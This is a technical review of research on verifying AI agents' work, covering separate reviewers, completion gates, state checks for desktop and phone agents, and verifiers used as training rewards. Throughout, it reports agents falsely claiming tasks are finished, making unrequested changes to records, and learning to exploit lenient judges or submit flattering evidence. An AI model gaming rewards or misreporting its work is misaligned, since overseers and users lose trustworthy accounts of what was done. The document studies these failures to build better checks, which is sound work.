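The separate reviewer was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, with a fresh context. It received the task and the agent's changes, and two of the four versions also gave it the agent's full trajectory. It could run its own checks but not alter the work. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an internet address, tested it and declared it finished. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and MiniMax-M2.5 fixed the pattern.

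Showing reviewers the full trajectory gave no consistent benefit and made the review 29 to 43% more expensive. In blind human comparisons on 18 visual tasks, the two reviewers that saw only the changes did better than the two that also saw the trajectory. Prompts did slightly worse than no intervention on those tasks.

These results favour using a separate reviewer over having the same agent check its work again. Self-checking also achieved little in Mohsin and colleagues' runs. Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks partly because they left room for improvement, and with so few tasks, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. In Luu's test, the 42 audits that used a separate agent were associated with worse results, though the original agent may have called for help mainly when the work was going badly.

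The reviewer can also make mistakes. If it approves faulty work, the run ends with the fault in place, and if it rejects correct work, the agent will probably change correct code, since agents readily made edits after an unexplained rejection. In the standard version, the agent's next submission passed without another review, so the reviewer didn't check the agent's changes. Using four independent reviewers instead of one raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by another 3.1 points and cost 1.33 times as much.

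### Choosing between them

| Option | Cost | Reference solution | When the scaffold changes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification reward | Many attempts per task, plus running their tests on other programs | Grading tests or a reference fix, in training | The model keeps what it learned, but the effect needs measuring again | Gaming the reward |
| Copying whole trajectories | Teacher runs and fine-tuning | A grader, in training | Large losses in the one test, which also changed the tasks | No practice on the student's own mistakes |
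| SCVD | Student and teacher runs, and fine-tuning | A grader, in training | Between −2.2 and +4.3 points in the same test | Copying weak checks from successful runs |
| Prompt | Little, unless the instructions are long | None | The team has to add and test it again | Superficial compliance |
| Gate with a fixed check | Running the check, plus any further work | None, but it needs trustworthy tests | The team has to install it again | Passing missing or untested work |
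| Separate reviewer | Up to 1.25× per run | None | The team has to install it again | Wrong objections and unreviewed repairs |

A team that can't train its model should start with a gate that runs whatever reliable tests it has, and add a separate reviewer for requirements the tests don't cover. A short instruction to run the finished work is easy to add and worth trying, but naming a testing technique is unlikely to help unless someone looks at the resulting tests. The gate could also replay the agent's own tests on the original code, as in Xu and Wu's feedback experiment.

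SCVD suits a team with graded tasks and a teacher that is clearly better than its student. It needs no mutants and has no reward formula to exploit, but the student can learn only checks that the teacher already makes. A developer whose model is already among the strongest may have no such teacher. In that case, a verification reward makes more sense because it can favour checks that no available model makes reliably. The two methods also work in sequence. Tao and colleagues trained their tester to imitate a stronger model before applying reinforcement learning.

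## Checking the final state in computer-use tasks

A completion gate for a coding agent can run tests, but few desktop, browser or phone tasks come with tests. The agent or its reviewer therefore often has only the last screenshot, which is weak evidence of the final state.

### What a screenshot can hide

A program draws its screen from its stored state, and different states can produce the same picture. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays a total. The cell may hold a formula or a typed number, and the sheet may contain hidden rows. When a correct state and a wrong one look identical, better image reading won't help a model tell them apart.

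The step an agent misses is often committing its changes. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short web tasks, each with a program that checks the committed state rather than the displayed one. In one task, a page has three similar tables labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to late payments in euros and then click that table's Apply button. If it selects both filters but doesn't click Apply, the screen shows the right values but the filters haven't been committed. The agent could also filter Payouts by mistake, so the checker requires that Orders and Payouts remain unfiltered.

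A rule-based analysis of 8,864 failed attempts by five models attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation and 11.2% to acting on the wrong target. When a language model labelled 2,752 failures of one model, the shares were 20.0% and 31.6%, respectively. The two analyses use different categories, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Other errors are off-screen. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to hide every listing marked Sold in a marketplace app. It hid one of the six and claimed to be finished. The other five were further down the list, so a model that checked the final screen accepted the claim.

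A screen that looks right at the end of a task may have looked the same before the agent started. In two of Coati's runs, the camera's shutter did not respond to the agent's taps, but the check still passed because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. TaskVM, the system described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), guards against this by requiring visible evidence that the change happened during the run.

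Duplicates are just as hard to see. If an agent clicks Submit twice because the page is slow, the confirmation can look the same for two orders as for one. An audit in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found duplicates on 2 of 200 tasks for one of its agents. The benchmark's graders checked only that the requested record existed, so they could not detect the duplicates.

Finally, the state can change after the agent has read it. One task in *EnvOS* (2026) changes the location of a clinic session while the agent is working, in some versions without notice. A scripted agent that rereads the sessions page before committing its choice scores 1.0, and one that relies on its first reading scores 0.8.

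### Ranking the evidence

For most tasks, the best evidence comes from the place where the result must persist. The table lists sources of evidence from weakest to strongest. The interface tree is the structured description of controls that an operating system or browser provides, mainly for screen readers.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | What the agent attempted | Whether the attempt worked |
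| Pixels | Appearance, layout, messages | Unsaved edits, formulas, anything off-screen |
| Interface tree | Exact text and the state of each control | Whether the program saved it; custom-drawn content |
| Saved file | Content that persisted, including formulas and hidden rows | Edits still in memory; whether the application uses this file |
| Application database | Records and settings that no screen shows | Whether a remote server received the change |
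| Server | The state that other users and systems will get | Changes still in progress |

The order changes when the user cares about appearance. If the task is to crop a photo or fix a chart's layout, the rendered image is the relevant evidence, and a database query adds little.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns similar distinctions into rules for a separate verifier. It calls evidence "asserted" if it records what the agent intended or claimed, and "attested" if it comes from an observation of the state. The verifier can use an agent's message that it saved a note to decide where to look, but never as proof. When the verifier has access to the machine, it marks a requirement as met after one attested read of stored data, and as unmet only after two separate checks contradict it. If the evidence settles neither, the verifier abstains.

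They compared this verifier with a model that judged screenshots and with a model-written script that inspected the machine once. The table shows the share of failed runs that each accepted as successful.

| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% of runs |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% of runs |
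| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% of runs |

The generated scripts did little better than the screenshots, partly because a script written without first exploring the application can query the wrong location. VeriCUA inspects the application before deciding what to check. *OpenComputer* (2026) builds graders in a similar way. A model first lists where an application keeps its state, such as a browser profile database or saved documents, and then chooses how to read each one.

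Counting abstentions as rejections lowers VeriCUA's error rates here. But greater strictness can't fully explain the lower rates, because VeriCUA also recognised more of the successful AndroidWorld runs than the screenshot judge did, the same share on ScienceBoard and only slightly fewer on OSWorld. Across the three environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports.

### A checking procedure

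The marketplace app in the sold-listings task has 40 listings, six of them marked Sold. Each row has controls to favourite, compare and hide the listing. A check of the task could go as follows.

1. **Name the required state first.** *SCOUT* (2026) has a model do this before it sees any attempt. The model lists what the task should produce, where each item would appear, and which probe would settle the question. Here, the six sold listings should be hidden and the other 34 should still be visible.
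2. **Keep a copy of the starting state.** The copy shows which six listings were marked Sold and what the rest of the app's data looked like.
3. **Read the result from where the app stores it.** If the app used a database table called `listings`, the check could be `SELECT id FROM listings WHERE sold = 1 AND hidden = 0`, which should return nothing.
4. **Run the same query on the starting copy.** It should return six listings, just as a good test fails on the buggy code.
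5. **Confirm that nothing else changed.** Exactly six rows should differ from the starting copy, and only in whether they are hidden. The favourites and the comparison list should be the same as before.
6. **Read again later if something may still be processing.** This marketplace works offline, so closing and reopening the app would be enough. With an online one, the check should query the server until the change appears or a deadline passes.

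Four invented outcomes show what each part of the procedure contributes.

| Outcome | Last screenshot | Sold listings not hidden in the database | Rows changed since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden, five further down the list | Looks right | 5 | 1 |
| All six hidden on screen, nothing saved | Looks right | 6 | 0 |
| All six hidden, and an unsold one too | Looks right | 0 | 7 |
| Exactly the six hidden | Looks right | 0 | 6 |

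### Changes nobody asked for

The third outcome passes any check that tests only for the requested result. A similar error occurred in ComponentBench, where an agent had to move the role Editor into a list of assigned roles. It dragged Admin there by mistake, later moved Editor as well, and left Admin in the list. A check that Editor was assigned would have passed, but the benchmark required the exact set of roles.

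*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls such changes collateral damage, which it defines as writes outside what the user authorised during an ordinary task. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *LegacyWorld* by comparing files, database rows and application state before and after each run. They tested six agents on 28 Windows workflows, many in medical and accounting software. They counted a run as a valid success if the agent reported completion and the state was right, with no unexpected changes, and as a valid failure if the agent didn't complete the task but left the monitored data in an acceptable state, usually unchanged.

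| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |

Each agent attempted each task only once with these instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. 40% of Kimi K2.5's reports of success were invalid, compared with 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 did no damage but completed only one task, so training needs to reward agents for doing the work as well as for leaving data intact.

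In one invalid success, an agent added a patient to a dental practice's records and returned a plausible summary of the new entry. The database comparison showed that the stored insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone would have to find and repair that record, whereas after a valid failure someone could run the task again.

A before-and-after comparison covers only the data someone chose to monitor, so it would miss an email sent from an unmonitored account. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead makes a separate pass over the trajectory to look for side effects, such as unrequested items in a shopping cart, because nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. The two methods work well together because the comparison can expose changes that aren't obvious from the agent's actions, and the trajectory can show actions whose effects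 fall outside the monitored data.

### Reading the result too early

An agent can check the right place and still get a misleading answer if the system hasn't finished updating. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied this in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, using a live data service whose storage sites take time to synchronise. Agents had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program read the site's state every three seconds for 30 seconds.

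The file did not arrive in time in 23 of 56 runs, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. In 20 of the 21, the agent had read something back before reporting completion.

| What the agent had read before its false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| No data at the target site | 6 |
| A successfully submitted transfer job, while the target still held zero bytes | 5 |
| A copy that was real but arrived after the deadline | 5 |
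| The total size of the parent folder instead of the file's size | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Waiting longer would have fixed only a few of these. Most of the missing files never arrived, because the agent had not ordered the transfer or had named the wrong target. In a separate comparison, some agents also received the exact target, the required state, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking. Missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 of 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

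One independent reading, taken when the agent made its report, caught 22 of the 23 failures in copying but missed 9 of the 16 in deleting a file from every site. This is presumably because a file can disappear from view before every site has removed its data. Deletion therefore needs repeated checks at each site.

Orzechowski and colleagues then made the program's result a condition for ending the run. After a failed check, the system waited or sent the agent back to try again. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with an artificial delay, 109 ended with a confirmed result and three ended as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, but they also checked only the number of bytes at the target, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed both checks. For the two models with recorded charges, the requirement added 5 to 17% to the model cost.

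### StateAct's finish gate

StateAct uses one general gate for all 108 long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which avoids the work of writing a separate condition for each task. Its main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, works mostly through code and delegates clicking to a helper. When the agent tries to finish, the system starts a checker with a fresh context. The checker receives the user's instruction word for word and can run commands, read files and query web pages.

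- **It doesn't see the agent's account.** The checker has no access to the agent's history, plan or reasons for finishing, so a confident explanation can't persuade it.
- **It reads stored state.** It looks at the formulas in a saved spreadsheet or the calendar's own data, not at the display.
- **It has to find the real deliverable.** If the only evidence is in a side file that the agent created, the checker rejects the work.
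- **It allows limited correction.** A rejection names the problem and sends the agent back, for up to three rounds.

In one calendar import, for example, the downloaded file contained all 14 events, but the calendar had saved only eight. The checker found that events were missing by reading the calendar's data.

The measured rates are less impressive. This table compares the gate's last verdict on each task with the benchmark's grade.

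| Last verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never tried to finish | 0 | 3 |

Eight of the nine final rejections were right, but the gate accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. By the earlier calculation, an acceptance multiplied the odds that the work was fully correct by only about 1.08, compared with 2.3 for the first checks of the terminal agents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to StateAct, because the table omits errors the agent repaired after an earlier rejection. The gate sent the agent back on 28 tasks, six of which ended fully correct. Without the gate, the system's average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%, and it completed 25 tasks instead of 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

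The misses occurred mainly because a value can be in the right place and still be wrong. Of the 79 tasks that were not fully correct, 38 failed mainly because the agent worked out a wrong value or misread the instruction. The checker can make the same mistake, a common-mode failure like those in coding agents' tests. Another 14 failed because of faults the gate should have caught, such as work saved in the wrong place.

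The gate sometimes catches a wrong value. In one task, it again worked out the status of each of 40 sales leads and found that one status came from an outdated record. The agent then corrected that status using a newer email. But the checker receives no copy of the starting state, so it can't systematically find unwanted changes.

### When the agent can see only the screen

Many real applications don't let an agent read their stored data. The medical and office systems that motivated LegacyWorld offer few programming interfaces, so people operate them by hand. VeriCUA had full administrative access to an Android emulator, but an app that someone installs on an ordinary phone normally can't open another app's database.

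Coati is one such agent. It reads the interface tree and screenshots, and keeps its own record of what happened. When it claims completion, a model compares the task with the current screen, the last result screen from every other app it used, and a record of any repeated action. For the sold listings, that record shows which items the agent handled, why it stopped, and whether it reached the end of the list. With this record, the agent succeeded in all five runs of the task.

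Without such a record, a careful check can also reject correct work. In one run of a repeated-action task, the agent had changed the app correctly, but the check rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed all six items. In such a task, a checker given only one screen can avoid this error only by accepting results it hasn't seen.

On the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, false completions fell from 8.0% of the agent's claims without these checks (9 of 112, in one trial) to 5.4% with them (16 of 299, over three trials). The improvement is uncertain because there were few false claims and only one trial without the checks. The checks rejected 61 claims over the three trials. The agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures, though some of the 40 may already have been right when the check rejected them. The success rate was 89.7% without the checks and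 averaged 86.5% with them, a difference that Ying and colleagues attribute to variation between trials.

Some of the remaining errors leave no visible trace. For example, a tap at the end of the brightness slider made it look full, but the setting was still below the maximum. Where possible, the agent should check the result in a second place, such as the order history after a purchase or the sent folder after an email. These checks take time. TaskVM, which also verifies results only from fresh screens, fully met the requirements of 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model, but took about 2.2 times as long.

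An agent has to check its work before it takes an action that is hard to undo. Before Coati presses a button such as "Submit order", it uses a model to check whether the screen shows every value the task requires. In one run, this check stopped Coati from ordering two copies when the user had asked for three.

A team can also make a screen-based checker stricter. The checker in *CANDID* (2026) has instructions to "prefer false negatives over false positives" and to require evidence that a save or send took effect. This strictness suits payments and medical records, but it will also send agents back to redo finished work, and a repeated payment may be worse than an uncertain one. The checker therefore needs a third verdict, "unverified", alongside pass and fail. In an earlier trial of Coati, two of the 116 completion checks timed out and the agent reported both tasks as done. The agent now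 reports such tasks as unverified.

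## Training computer-use agents to check and show evidence

A user can accept "unverified" as an answer, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from tests. Desktop and phone tasks need a verifier, a script or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. Training then teaches the agent to produce results the verifier accepts, even where the verifier is wrong.

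### Where the reward can come from

The most direct verifier is a script that checks the final state, as in OSWorld. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates tasks and their scripts automatically. Each script must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference completion, much as a fail-to-pass test must fail on the buggy code and pass on the fix. A later stage compares the script with the instruction, because a script can meet both conditions and still test for the wrong thing.

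Grading scripts tend to be too strict. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 361 OSWorld tasks. They found no mistakes among the runs the scripts had passed, but two annotators agreed that 34 of the rejected runs, about a fifth of all rejections, were correct. In one of these runs, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted spellings.

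A model that judges recorded screenshots needs no script for each task, but it is often too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested many such judges on human-labelled runs and found that their main error was accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. Careful design helps reduce this error. The judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. On 140 web runs, it accepted only 1% of the failures but rejected 32% of the successes. Two older judges accepted 45% and 22% of the failures. Giving them a newer model mostly made them stricter. The one that had accepted 45% of failures then accepted 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

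The remaining option is a verifier that acts in the environment after the agent stops. It can open the saved file or look through the settings, so it isn't limited to what the agent displayed. It uses more compute per attempt, and its clicks can change the state it is inspecting.

### What verifier errors do to learning

A false pass rewards wrong work, and a false failure withholds the reward from correct work. Let u be the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes and v the share of right attempts that it fails. A right attempt earns 1 − v on average and a wrong one earns u, so the difference is

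J = 1 − u − v

Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, that when errors are random, learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Training standardises rewards within each group of attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that after this step, correct attempts have an average advantage J/σ higher than incorrect ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

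Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 attempts right.

| Verifier | J | Right attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 20 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Strict: u = 10%, v = 30% | 0.6 | 14 | 8 | 1.45 |
| Lenient: u = 30%, v = 10% | 0.6 | 18 | 24 | 1.22 |
| Coin flip: u = v = 50% | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The strict and lenient verifiers have the same J, but the lenient one rewards more wrong attempts than right ones and gives a weaker signal. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the strict one gives the weaker signal. False passes are therefore most harmful early in training or on hard tasks.

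Agents can tolerate quite a lot of random error in test results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the results in a coding experiment. The best score was 0.892 when the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. At 50%, the test results carry no information, but the score still reached 0.781, which makes that a fairer baseline than zero. Most settings were run only once.

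Verifier errors do much more harm when an agent can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A low false-pass rate before training offers little protection, because the agent will learn to produce more of whatever the verifier passes.

*SeekJudge* (2026) measured this in computer-use training. Three agents were each trained for 75 steps, with rewards from a different model judge for each agent. OSWorld's scripts scored the same attempts, but their scores did not affect the reward.

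| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate, points | Rise in the scripts' pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

CUAJudge's verdicts showed its agent improving about six times as much as the scripts did. The scripts reject some correct work, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point difference. OS-Themis was stricter than the scripts throughout, yet its agent improved no more than CUAJudge's, so strictness alone isn't enough.

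One partial remedy is to adjust the reward for the evaluator's error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* and gained 5.1 points over the unadjusted reward. The simplest adjustment subtracts u from the reward and divides the result by J. This would have no effect in a method that standardises rewards within a group, because the standardisation cancels it.

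Another remedy is to ask the judge several times and require a unanimous pass. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that a system called ZeroGUI does this. If the lenient verifier's errors were independent, requiring three unanimous votes would cut false passes from 30% to 3% but raise false failures from 10% to 27%, for a J of 0.70. Real votes are less independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

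### SmartSnap: the agent collects the evidence

All of these verifiers leave the agent out of the checking. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained phone agents to complete a task and then prove they had done so. The agent ends its run by submitting a message and the numbers of one to three earlier steps. A program retrieves the action and resulting screen from each of those steps and passes them to a judge, so the agent can choose the evidence but can't rewrite it.

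SmartSnap's prompt encourages the agent to take extra actions if the run so far contains no good proof that the task is done. After installing a browser extension, for example, the agent has seen only a dialog box close. Looking for the extension's icon in the toolbar gives better evidence. These extra actions are the part of SmartSnap that most resembles a substantive check, since the icon would be missing if the installation had failed.

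The judge, DeepSeek-R1, has instructions to treat anything not shown as not having happened. It also has to cite the screen that supports each statement. The reward is

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

- **R_validity** is 0.2 if the evidence is relevant to the task. A screen showing that Wi-Fi is still on counts as relevant to "turn off Wi-Fi", even though it proves failure.
- **R_complete** is another 0.8 if the evidence proves success in at least two of three judgements.
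- **R_format** is −1.0 if the output breaks the required format.
- **R_concise** is a small penalty that grows with the amount of evidence.

Cai and colleagues trained their agents on 726 tasks and tested them on AndroidLab's 138 tasks. The agents worked from a text version of the interface tree rather than images.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on standard demonstrations | Fine-tuned with evidence | Then reinforcement learning |
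|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched the much larger DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 36.2% without this training. But the paper doesn't show how much the evidence requirement contributed, because it has no ablation that removes only that requirement. The closest comparison is between the two kinds of fine-tuning. Both used the same tasks, but the demonstrations with evidence also came from different and possibly better models. Reinforcement learning without evidence might have produced similar gains. Another model judge determined the success rates by reading the whole trajectory.

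During reinforcement learning, the agents came to submit about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task and took fewer steps. Llama eventually submitted only the last screen most of the time, so it had learned little about choosing evidence. But in one Qwen3 8B run, the agent recorded an expense and submitted separate screens for the amount, date and type.

### Can selected evidence mislead the judge?

Genuine evidence can still mislead the judge, because the judge receives only what the agent selected. Suppose an agent is asked to turn Wi-Fi off. It does so and records the screen, then accidentally turns Wi-Fi back on while doing something else. The screen it submits is genuine and shows success, but the final state is wrong. The judge has a rule to trust the later of two conflicting screens, but this helps only if the agent submits both.

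Screenshots chosen by the agent can also fail to show unwanted changes. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one. A screenshot of one clip would look like good proof that the task was done. The judge would need to see the whole folder to notice the extra clips, but in SmartSnap it can't request more evidence.

If showing a flattering screen earns 1.0 and showing a complete one earns 0.2, training favours showing the flattering one. Cai and colleagues limit how much evidence an agent can submit, partly so that it can't overwhelm the judge, but they don't report how often the judge accepted failed runs. AndroidLab has its own rule-based checks, which Cai and colleagues avoided using as a reward because such checks take a lot of work to write. Running those checks on a sample of the accepted runs would have given a false-pass rate.

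The reward also doesn't encourage honest reporting. The judge must return failure whenever the agent admits failure, and the agent's prompt forbids it to call a task impossible. An agent that fails but provides relevant evidence earns 0.2 if it admits the failure. If it falsely claims success, it earns the same 0.2 plus a chance of another 0.8. If the judge wrongly accepts one such claim in ten, a false claim earns 0.28 on average. A small penalty for claims that the evidence contradicts would make the average reward higher for admitting failure.

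### Verifiers that investigate

VAGEN, the system Cui and colleagues built, leaves the agent alone and gives the verifier tools. It works from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

1. It looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and analysis, which may be wrong.
2. If that doesn't settle the question, it opens earlier screenshots.
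3. If the answer still isn't clear, it runs commands or operates the applications itself.

For an agent that was supposed to buy a book, the last stage might mean opening the list of orders.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, VAGEN agreed with the corrected human labels on 92.9% of that model's own OSWorld runs. A judge that used the same model to read the action history and the last 15 screenshots agreed on 84.7%. Calculated from the published precision and recall, VAGEN's false-pass rate is about 11% and its false-failure rate about 5%, compared with 24% and 10% for the judge. J is therefore about 0.84 for VAGEN and 0.66 for the judge.

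VAGEN's ability to act in the environment accounts for much of the difference. Without the tools for doing so, its accuracy, measured against the scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. Removing only the ability to click and type lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while removing shell commands and Python lowered it by 1.1.

Cui and colleagues then used VAGEN's verdicts to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. Training with ProRe, an earlier investigating verifier, instead raised it to 30.5%.

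### Training the verifier itself

Two teams published unrelated verifiers called VeriCUA in October 2026. The one by Sun and colleagues relies on prompting, while Wang, Lu and colleagues trained theirs (*Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, 2026).

VeriCUA has two parts, a judge and a probe. The judge turns the task into a few criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It sends unresolved criteria to the probe, a separate model that operates the computer and returns evidence, for at most two rounds. Only the judge is trained. A good request tells the probe where to look. To find out whether a presentation setting was off, the trained judge named the menu that contained it, and the probe found it in two steps. When a request didn't include the location, the probe took nine steps and found no answer.

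The table shows how often the verdicts matched the benchmarks' scripts.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 1B | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Prompted, 4B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Prompted, GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Trained, 1B | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| Trained, 4B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

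Prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged 68–70%, and Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than size. But on OSWorld, GPT-5.4 scored eight points higher than the prompted 4B judge and matched the trained one. Poor results on phone tasks lowered its average. The stronger evidence for training is that the 1B judge, trained only on OSWorld, had a higher average than every prompted judge.

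The judge's reward also teaches it when to stop.

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the judge is right with probability q from the screenshots alone and r after probing, its expected reward is 1.7q − 0.7 without the probe and r − 0.3 with it. Probing raises the expected reward when r > 1.7q − 0.4. At q = 0.7, the probe has to raise accuracy above 79%. Above q = 0.82, no probe can raise the expected reward, so the judge learns to skip probing even though it still makes a fair number of errors.

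The trained verifier then supplied the rewards for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The share of OSWorld tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or from 123 to 132 of 280 tasks. The same system solved 128 tasks with an untrained judge and 127 with a screenshot judge, so the advantage of training the verifier is four or five tasks. The agent also solved 17 of 74 tasks involving several applications, up from 13, although its training included no such tasks. All of these differences are small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm them.

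According to the training log, the verifier used its probe for only about 4% of its decisions, so nearly all of the reward came from reading recordings. Training the judge cut false failures from 10.0% to 4.6%, but 18.6% of its verdicts still disagreed with the scripts. In most of these disagreements, the judge must have passed work that the scripts failed, though some of that work may have been correct.

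### A verifier that can abstain

Sun and colleagues did not use VeriCUA to train an agent, but its error rates show how often it would give the wrong reward. The last two columns count abstentions as failures.

| Environment | Accuracy | Accuracy when it decided | Successful runs it would reward | J, with a generated script's in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 90.5% | 95.1% | 87.9% | 0.80 (0.68) |
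| OSWorld | 79.5% | 88.7% | 71.3% | 0.57 (0.52) |
| ScienceBoard | 86.4% | 91.6% | 60.0% | 0.55 (0.51) |

On ScienceBoard, the verifier accepts very few failures but would give no reward for 40% of the successes, so its J is hardly better than the model-written script's. A team could instead leave undecided attempts out of training, but the agent might then learn little from tasks whose results are hard to inspect.

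VeriCUA's real accuracy on OSWorld is probably higher than measured. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official script was at fault in about 18 of the 28 runs that VeriCUA seemed to have passed wrongly.

In these cases, verifiers wrongly accepted some runs and wrongly rejected others. For the three video clips, a screenshot judge and a generated script both accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media records. In another run, the agent had queued songs in the right order, but only the player's database showed this. The screenshot judge and the script rejected that run, and VeriCUA accepted it. In a recorded phone task, the agent chose a park even though a map 18 steps before the end had shown a closer one. Two of three screenshot judges missed the closer park.

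### Does a better verifier produce an agent that checks?

Training a verifier is different from training an agent to check its own work. In the experiments with VAGEN and with Wang, Lu and colleagues' system, the agent received only a 1 or a 0, not the evidence behind it. Both papers measured how many tasks the agent solved afterwards, but not whether it inspected its results more often, caught more mistakes or made fewer false claims. The agent could have improved just by clicking more accurately.

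Rewarding only task success should improve an agent's checking somewhat, because an agent that finds and fixes a mistake before stopping earns more reward. The best evidence comes from coding. When Mohsin and colleagues rewarded their agent only for correct patches, its tests became somewhat more informative, and when they also rewarded the tests, the tests improved much more. It is unknown whether this holds for desktop agents.

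SmartSnap comes closer, because the agent itself has to look for proof. But an agent can choose screens that will persuade a judge without finding out whether the task has failed, and the paper doesn't test what its agents do when they find evidence that they failed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trains the agent more directly to decide when to stop, using one completion verifier both as a reward and as a source of judgements for the agent to imitate. The paper also reports that further tests contradicted three of its own claims, and it argues for repeating every run.

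The measures that Luo and colleagues used for terminal agents would answer this question. A team could save a set of finished desktop states, some correct and some with a hidden mistake, such as an unsaved edit. It could then have the agent continue from each state without a verifier, both before and after training. If training has taught the agent to check its work, it should find more of the mistakes without disturbing more of the correct results. Until someone runs that test, a team that trains with an outside verifier should keep using one to confirm completion after the agent is deployed.
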